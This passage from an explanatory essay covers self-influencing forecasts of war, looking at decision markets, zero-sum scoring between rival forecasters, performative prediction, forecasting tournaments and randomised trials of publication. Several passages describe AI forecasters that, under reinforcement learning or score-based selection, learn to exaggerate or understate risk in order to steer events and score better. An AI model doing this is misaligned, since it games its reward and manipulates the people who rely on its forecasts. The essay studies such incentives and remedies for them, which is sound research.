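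The same thing can happen in a market. Robin Hanson, who helped to design the Policy Analysis Market, had suggested running one market for each possible action and cancelling all trades in the markets for actions not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader could exploit this. Suppose a company will invest in either solar or wind power, and market prices imply a two-thirds chance that solar would make a profit and a 40% chance that wind would. A trader who agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third should lower the solar price to match. But the company would then choose wind, and the trader would earn nothing for correcting the solar price. If the trader also pushes the wind price down to zero, the company chooses solar and the trader collects the reward for the correction.

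Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker must also divide the score by the probability of choosing the action that was taken. Suppose the minister chooses the safer-looking option with 90% probability and the other with 10%. If the minister calls up the reserves against the forecaster's advice, the forecaster's score is multiplied by ten. An honest forecaster expects a total of 0.25 + 0.19, whichever option looks safer. Claiming that talks carry an 80% risk adds 0.09, the square of the 0.3 exaggeration, so lying no longer helps the forecaster. Chen and colleagues compare the minister to an overworked teaching assistant who marks one question on each exam paper. Students will prepare for all the questions only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives extra weight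 to those least likely to be marked.

In this example, the lottery raises the average risk of war from 50% to 52.5%. If the minister chose the worse option in only one crisis in a hundred, the increase would be a quarter of a percentage point, but the forecaster's pay would depend heavily on a few scores multiplied by a hundred. Cabinets are unlikely to agree to either lottery. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters don't have to know the odds of each action, as long as they trust that none is impossible. Most cabinets are unpredictable enough for forecasters to trust this. But someone must still know the odds to calculate the scores, and Boeken and colleagues doubt whether anyone can estimate them without bias.

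Paying the forecaster for results avoids the lottery. Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can get an honest recommendation from a single expert this way, and Boeken and colleagues add a way to get an honest forecast too. Suppose the minister pays $100 if peace holds, plus a bonus of up to $20 for the accuracy of the forecast about the action taken. In the example above, an honest forecaster expects about $65, while one who lies about the talks expects about $41. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between the two options, here $25, or the forecaster might again prefer the more predictable option.

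This requires a minister who always follows the forecast. It also gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which some safety researchers want to avoid in an AI. A system rewarded for peace might bring it about in other ways, such as by understating a threat so that an army doesn't resist it.

### Two forecasters against each other

A contest between two forecasters also removes the need for a lottery. In Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), each forecaster's reward is its own score minus its rival's. If both know the same things and tell the truth, each expects zero whatever the minister does, so neither gains by steering the decision. If both claimed that talks carry an 80% risk, either could switch to 50%, bring about the talks and beat the other. Hudson proves that only a zero-sum contest like this lets a decision-maker get honest forecasts and always take the best action. In small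 training experiments, models that competed this way did not learn to influence outcomes, even where they could have benefited. Competition also removed the habit from models that already had it, faster and more thoroughly than removing the incentive did.

The same subtraction works for a single public forecast, because the unpredictability term is the same for both forecasters and cancels out. Suppose two institutes publish forecasts in the high-tension example and readers respond to the average. If both publish 70%, both are correct. If one switches to 100%, the average rises to 85% and the risk to 77.5%. The institute that exaggerated is then off by 22.5 points and its rival by 7.5, so it scores worse than its rival.

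The guarantee depends on the forecasters having the same beliefs. A forecaster with secret information would gain most from the action its rival misjudged most badly, so it would have a reason to steer the minister toward that action. Two copies of one AI system come closer to having the same beliefs. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) also note in *Decision-Relevant Predictions* that forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest only about the action taken. They have no reason to lie about the other actions, but none to be honest either.

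Their paper extends the idea to choosing which outcomes a forecast should cover. A minister who asks only about "war" may not learn that talks risk a skirmish while a call-up risks a general war. In their scheme, one AI proposes the shortest list of outcomes it thinks the minister needs, and a second AI may split any of them. If the split changes the minister's decision, the second AI gains and the first loses. They prove that a single forecaster can't have a reliable incentive to give the right list.

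### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers meet the same conflict when a model's predictions change the data it will see next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a model performatively optimal if no other model would score better when each is scored on the data it brings about. A model is performatively stable if no other model would score better on the data that the stable model brings about. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecast of a single probability is stable exactly when it is correct. The optimal forecast is the one that scores best once its own influence is taken into account.

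Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 62.5% is stable, because it makes the chance of heads exactly 62.5%. The optimal forecast is 66.7%, although the chance of heads is then only 63.3%. As *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes, an optimal model never has a worse expected score than a stable one. A company that judges models only by their live scores will therefore tend to prefer the one with exaggerated forecasts.

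Some researchers think this is the right preference. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) compares a stable model to a person in an online echo chamber, who only hears their own ideas confirmed, and points out that stable models can score very badly. If f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, the only correct forecast is 50%, which has an expected score of 0.25, whereas forecasts of 0% and 100% both have an expected score of 0.05. The lower score may be worth having for a business that loses money on every wrong prediction, but not for an institute that wants to avoid war.

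### What training teaches an AI forecaster

Whether an AI learns to give stable or optimal forecasts depends on what its training compares. In the simplest method, the training program publishes a forecast, waits for the outcome and moves the number a little towards what happened. This correction doesn't account for the forecast's effect on the outcome. In the high-tension example, if a system started by forecasting 100%, war would follow in 85% of crises, so the corrections would on average lower its forecast until it reached 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of training, known as repeated gradient descent, leads to correct forecasts if the forecaster's influence is not too strong.

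Retraining on each new batch of outcomes can also lead to a stable model, just as the forecasts of 60%, 30%, 45% and so on approached 40% in the defence example. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this works when a small change in the model causes only a small change in the world and the scoring penalty is smooth and curved enough. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that a flawed model is in use during every round, which for a conflict forecaster means a wrong forecast in a real crisis each time. According to *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), releasing a new model after every observation can shift the world so much that the corrections fail to converge.

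Reinforcement learning, which tries different actions and repeats the ones that earn the most reward, has the opposite effect. Suppose a program tries many forecasts in crises like the high-tension one and records how each scores. Because 100% scores better than 70%, the program will publish it more often, even without a theory of war or any intention to cause one. Oesterheld and colleagues list several training methods with this effect, including any that estimate a score for each possible forecast and choose the one with the highest estimate.

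The danger arises only if the system learns from events that its own forecasts could have affected. Training only on past events avoids it with any method, and so does using a counterfactual oracle.

Companies can also reward influence without meaning to. Suppose a company trains ten versions of its forecaster by the simple correction method, publishes forecasts from all of them and keeps the one with the best record after a year. A version that happened to exaggerate in ways that made events more predictable would have an advantage. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that automated searches for better training methods could similarly favour methods that exploit influence, even if each training step ignores it.

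They find that a prediction market should end up close to a correct forecast if each trader has only a small weight in it, because no small trader can move the price enough to profit from changing the event. This result does not apply to a market dominated by a few large accounts.

### What an institute would have to know

A reader who suspects that a forecaster is maximising a Brier score can use the forecast without knowing the whole response function. If the forecast is 10%, and each percentage point added to the forecast moves the risk by at most a fifth of a point, the true risk must be between 2% and 18%. If warnings are known to be self-fulfilling in such crises, the risk is probably towards the upper end of that range, because the forecaster gains by understating it. If warnings are self-defeating, the risk is probably towards the lower end.

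The exponential scoring rule also needs only a limit on the slope, but it works less well if that limit is wrong. An institute that sets K = 50 because it thinks the slope is at most one half expects errors below 1 point. If ministers react four times as strongly as it assumed, the errors can reach 4 points. If they act at a threshold, as the United Nations did in the peacekeeping example, the response function has a jump, and its slope has no finite limit.

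The correction method can approach the correct forecast without anyone knowing f, whereas finding the best-scoring forecast requires knowing f or experimenting with false numbers. But both assume that the same forecast would have the same effect each time. Perdomo and colleagues build this assumption into their definition, and it seems doubtful for wars. Readers will give more weight to a warning if the last one preceded an invasion, and may give less after a false alarm. The institute would then be correcting its forecast for how readers used to respond.

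A large AI company could measure its influence more easily on small events. Suppose it randomly published forecasts 5 points too high on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 5 points too low on the rest. If the risks were around 40% and each one-point change in a forecast moved the risk by a tenth of a point, the company would need about 75,000 questions to detect the effect reliably. A busy forecasting service might handle that many in a year, but no conflict institute ever will. The company could use the results to decide how far to correct its forecasts, but a score-maximising system could also use them to learn which way to shift its forecasts to improve its score.

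## Forecasting tournaments and trials of publication

Suppose a forecaster in a tournament puts the chance of war at 60%. Ministers read the forecast and call up the reserves, and there is no war. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.36, while a sceptic who said 10% scores 0.01. If the call-up cut the risk from 60% to 10%, then over many such crises the forecaster would average 0.34 and the sceptic 0.09. The sceptic's score would be better (lower) only because ministers acted on the forecaster's warnings. If they had ignored the warnings, the averages would have been 0.24 and 0.49.

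The result is partly fair. Most tournament questions ask whether a war will happen, and the answer depends partly on what governments do to stop it. Some forecasters forget this. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* uses Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias" for underestimating how far society will adapt to a danger. The sceptic may have expected the call-up, but another sceptic may have thought the troops were bluffing. Organisers who see only the 10% forecast and the peaceful outcome can't tell the two apart.

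### The rules of four tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament among five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the intelligence community chose more than 200 questions, on subjects such as oil prices and clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. IARPA (2017) did not release the forecasts to the public until about two years after the tournament ended. But the agency is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so its staff could quickly pass a warning to people able to act on it while a question was still open.

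IARPA averaged Brier scores over time as well as over questions, so a forecaster whose warning was heeded could reduce the penalty by updating. Suppose a question stays open for ten weeks and the conflict doesn't happen. Someone who says 60% for two weeks, then 10% for the other eight once the reserves are in place, averages 0.08, compared with 0.36 for staying at 60%.

On Metaculus, any user can propose a question and moderators choose which ones to publish. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site also averages over time, but uses the logarithmic score. A forecaster's "peer score" is the average difference between their score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. If the forecaster who warned and the sceptic were the only entrants and neither updated, their peer scores would be −81 and +81. Metaculus hides the community's combined forecast when a question opens,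 because early forecasts could bias later ones and people could copy the crowd. Once the forecast is revealed, anyone can read it, including the governments concerned.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* discourages questions that would give someone a reason to do harm to be proved right. Moderators can make exceptions where the public interest is clear, as it presumably is for wars. The rule covers forecasters who might interfere with an event, but not a general who reads the forecast and reacts to it.

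ForecastBench automatically draws half of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half from databases, including ACLED, which tracks conflict and protests worldwide. Deadlines for the database questions range from seven days to ten years ahead (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that AI teams have one day to answer and that the organisers publish every team's forecasts a day later. This schedule ensures that no model has seen the answers, but a forecast of violence may be public for years before its deadline.

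The team behind the VIEWS early-warning system has held its own contest, described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen teams forecast deaths in fighting for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, for whole countries, small squares of land or both. The organisers asked for a range of possible death tolls with probabilities, instead of a single figure. Teams submitted their final forecasts in late June 2024, and the organisers put them all on a public website.

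The main measure in the VIEWS contest extends the Brier score to such forecasts by adding up squared errors over the whole range of death tolls. If a team gives a 60% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 40% chance of none, and peace holds, it scores 0.36 × 1,000 = 360. A team that gave the 1,000 deaths only a 10% chance scores 10. The penalty for a heeded warning therefore grows with the size of the war it may have prevented. In an earlier VIEWS competition, most models did worse than a rule that always forecast no change. In a peaceful country, that rule always forecasts continued peace, so it scores better than a forecast that warned of war whenever the warning works.

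A committee that included a German foreign ministry official was to judge the entries on other merits as well as their scores. In principle it could make allowance for a forecast that scored badly because people acted on its warning, but Hegre and colleagues give only creative innovations and replicability as examples of other merits.

### Sealed forecasts and short horizons

Organisers could seal every forecast until the event's deadline has passed. Nobody would react to the forecasts, so the risk would stay at the no-publication probability, and an ordinary proper scoring rule would work as intended. But the people whom the forecasts could have warned would get no warning, as happens when an institute erases a counterfactual oracle's answer. Sealing therefore makes sense for a test of skill, such as a ministry's trial of several AI systems before it buys one, but it defeats the purpose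 of an early-warning system.

To keep forecasts from affecting a conflict, a tournament has to keep them secret until the outcome is known, not just until entries close. *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* describes tournaments for bots that Metaculus launched in 2024, in which each question stayed open for 24 hours, no community forecast appeared, and only a bot's final forecast counted. Those rules stop bots from copying the crowd, but they wouldn't stop a government from reacting to forecasts it saw after the close and before the event. The forecasts also have to be kept from officials, since Israeli ministers acted on secret estimates in 1973.

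Evaluators can also score only forecasts of the very near future, before anyone has had time to respond. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covered the second wave of the pandemic. From October to December 2020, thirteen teams forecast weekly cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. The researchers set their evaluation method in advance and concentrated on forecasts for one and two weeks ahead, which new restrictions were less likely to affect. Boeken and colleagues mention this approach as an alternative to conditional forecasts.

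Beyond two weeks, almost no method forecast cases meaningfully better than a rule that next week would be like last week, which is why they stopped there. In early November, many models predicted far too many German cases, probably because a partial lockdown and new testing rules had flattened the curve. A panel of people was among the methods that adjusted quickly, because its members could take the restrictions into account before the effects showed up in the data.

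Short horizons work less well for war than for epidemics. Next week's cases are partly settled already, because people infected before a lockdown take time to fall ill and test positive, whereas an army can move overnight. A warning that gives the threatened country time to call up its reserves also gives it time to change the outcome. Skill at forecasting next week's fighting also may not carry over to forecasting next year's invasions.

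Existing tournaments could look for signs that forecasts influence events with little extra work. ForecastBench could report scores on its seven-day questions separately, and the VIEWS team could do the same for July 2024, when the forecasts had been public for a few weeks at most. If an entrant did well on these and badly on longer-range forecasts, one possible reason would be that the forecasts had changed the outcomes.

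### Questions with an "if"

Organisers can also ask for the chance of war under each response. One stated aim of IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* programme was to find better ways to collect such conditional probabilities. On Metaculus, a "conditional pair" links two existing questions, for instance whether the neighbour will call up its reserves by March and whether an invasion will follow by June. Forecasters give one probability of invasion if the call-up happens and another if it doesn't. Metaculus then cancels the branch that didn't happen and scores the other as a normal question.

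Suppose the forecaster who warned puts the chance of conflict at 60% without a call-up and 10% with one, while the sceptic says 10% for both. The neighbour calls up its reserves and peace holds. Both get a Brier score of 0.01 on their forecasts for a call-up, so the warning no longer hurts its author's score. But it doesn't improve the score either, and a scaremonger who said 95% without a call-up and 10% with one would score the same. The three disagreed only about what would happen without a call-up, and for that crisis nobody can ever score those forecasts.

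In ForecastBench's original design, half of the questions for AI systems were pairs, and the systems had to give a probability for every combination of outcomes. A system that gives a military call-up a 50% chance, and a call-up followed by war a 5% chance, implies a 10% risk of war after a call-up. The organisers left these questions out of the human survey because experts' time is expensive. They also formed each pair from a single source without looking for causal links, so probably few pairs linked a decision to the war it might prevent.

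### Rivals on the same question

The peer score compares forecasters who faced the same event, so nobody gains by picking easy questions. For its market questions, ForecastBench similarly subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, according to Dominus. Such comparisons stay fair if no single entrant has much influence on the event, even if the tournament as a whole does.

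Suppose a hundred entrants, whose forecasts are equally widely read, forecast the crisis in the mobilisation example, and readers react to the average. If all of them say 40%, the risk is 40%. If one says 0% instead, the average falls to 39.6% and the risk to 39.8%. That entrant's forecast is then off by 39.8 points and the others' by 0.2. Each entrant therefore does best by forecasting the risk that will follow from everyone's forecasts, which is the same for all of them.

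The comparison fails if people read one entrant far more than the rest. In the table below, the widely read entrant forecasts 60% and an unread rival forecasts 20%. The no-publication probability is 60% in the defence example, which matches the widely read entrant's forecast, but 20% in the mobilisation example, which matches the rival's.

| Example | Do people read the 60% forecast? | Risk of war | Expected score of the 60% forecast | Expected score of the 20% forecast |
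|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | No | 60% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Defence | Yes | 30% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Mobilisation | No | 20% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Mobilisation | Yes | 50% | 0.26 | 0.34 |

In both examples, the better analyst gets the better score if nobody reads either forecast, but the worse analyst does if people read the 60% forecast. In the defence example, publishing the warning lowers the odds of conflict and so ruins its author's score. In the mobilisation example, publishing a false alarm raises the odds until the forecast is nearly accurate.

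A widely read entrant could also exploit the comparison on purpose. Suppose readers respond so strongly to its forecast p that the risk of conflict becomes f(p) = 0.08 + 0.8p. The correct forecast is then 40%, and the unread rivals all publish it. If the widely read entrant publishes 100%, the risk rises to 88%, so its forecast is wrong by 12 points and its rivals' by 48. Against rivals who publish the correct forecast, this trick works whenever each one-point change in the entrant's forecast moves the risk by more than half a point. Rivals who saw the 100% in time could switch to 88% and win, so hiding forecasts for a period to prevent copying also makes the trick easier.

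Scoring a forecast against a market price adds another weakness, because the forecast can move the price. Until a market question on ForecastBench resolves, Karger and colleagues score each forecast against the market's price from the day before. An AI that says 60% when the price is 20% starts with an interim penalty of 0.16. If traders copy the AI and push the price to 50%, the penalty falls to 0.01 although nothing has happened at the border. A score based on the final outcome eventually replaces the interim one, but for a question about next year that may take a long time.

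Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench compares its 2024 superforecasters with newer AI systems by adjusting for question difficulty. That adjustment wouldn't correct for a difference in how many people read and acted on the two groups' forecasts.

### A record of who read what

Metaculus records the exact time of each forecast. Organisers could also record when each forecast became public, how many people opened it, which newspapers quoted it and which officials were briefed on it. They could then publish separate results for widely read and little-read questions. The log would also help them check a forecaster's claim that a government heeded a warning, because an order issued before the forecast can't have been a response to it.

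Logging who reads which forecasts costs little money, but ministries have good reasons to keep their reading private, and the governments that use VIEWS rarely tell the researchers how they use it. A log also can't show what would have happened without the forecast. People read most about the most dangerous crises, so widely read questions would differ from the others even if the forecasts had no effect.

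With such a record, organisers could cancel every question on which a government responded to a warning, but this would protect forecasters who raise false alarms as well as the forecaster in the opening example. A scaremonger who set off ten needless alerts would have all ten questions cancelled and no errors counted against them.

### Publishing by lottery

None of these remedies measures how much a published forecast changes the odds of violence, but a randomised trial would. Researchers could take many districts that a model rates as similarly risky, publish the forecasts for a randomly chosen half, and withhold the rest. Random selection should make the two groups equally dangerous on average, so any difference in violence beyond what chance would produce is the effect of publication.

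The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is the risk without publication and p₂ the risk with it. The factor 7.84 comes from the usual standards, which are an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of announcing one that doesn't exist. For a fall from 20% to 15%, n is about 900. The researchers would expect 180 conflicts in the districts without published forecasts and 135 in the others.

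| Risk without publication | Risk with publication | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 20% | 18% | 6,000 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |

Such a trial is feasible for local violence but not for large wars. A country with 600 districts at this level of risk could provide the 1,800 cases in three years. But large civil wars begin in about 2% of country-years, so the trial in the last row of the table would take about 127 years with 170 countries. Wars between states are rarer still. A trial on local violence would also provide little evidence about large wars, because a district governor and a war cabinet may react to a warning very differently.

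If the army moves troops into a district with a published warning, it may take them from the district next door. Researchers could deal with this by running the lottery among groups of neighbouring districts, but even a local trial would then need more cases than the formula gives. With ten districts in a group and a slight correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, each half of the trial would need about 1,300 cases instead of 900.

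Leaks would weaken the trial more. If people in half of the withheld districts got the same forecast from a chatbot or another website, the average risk in the withheld districts would be 17.5% instead of 20%, and the researchers would need about 3,400 cases in each half of the trial. A trial that began after everyone had an AI forecaster would measure only the effect of one more forecast.

The records of violence could be misleading too. A published warning may bring journalists to a district, and they may report deaths that would otherwise go unrecorded. Publication would then seem to cause violence. Bracher and colleagues had a similar problem with Covid-19 because Poland changed its rules on who could get a test, so case numbers from different months were no longer comparable.

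An average can also hide opposite effects. If publication prevents five conflicts per hundred districts where people respond by calling in mediators, and causes five per hundred where they respond by arming, a trial with equal numbers of each kind of district would show no average effect. To detect both effects, researchers would have to define the groups in advance and recruit enough districts for each.

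### Who goes without a warning

One objection to a trial is that it deliberately leaves some people unwarned. If publication cuts the risk of conflict from 20% to 15%, withholding the forecasts in 900 cases would mean about 45 extra conflicts, and the families caught up in them will not have agreed to take part.

One argument for withholding some forecasts at random is that researchers don't know in advance whether publication helps. If it raised the risk of conflict by five percentage points, the districts whose forecasts were withheld would be safer, and organisations that publish every forecast would be doing harm without finding out. Doctors use the same argument to justify testing a drug against a placebo when they don't know which is better. The argument weakens as the danger rises, because a warning can help people escape even if it doesn't prevent the fighting. The organisers could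 give every forecast to aid agencies in confidence and randomise only public release. They could also exempt the most dangerous districts, but they would then learn nothing about the places where a warning matters most.

Staggered release meets much of the objection because every district eventually gets its forecasts and the lottery decides only the order. This is easiest to defend when a system is expanding and can't reach everyone at once. Hegre and colleagues (2024), in a draft of the rules for the VIEWS contest, said that VIEWS was expanding its small-area forecasts to the whole world. Choosing the order of any remaining regions by lottery would not take forecasts away from anyone who already had them.

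Suppose there are 900 districts and the organisers release forecasts to another 300 of them at the start of each year. They can compare 300 districts that have forecasts with 600 that don't in the first year, and 600 with 300 in the second, which makes 900 cases of each kind over the two years. Because the split within each year is uneven, they would need about an eighth more districts than with an even split for the same precision, and somewhat more again because the same districts appear twice. The last 300 districts would wait two years for their forecasts.
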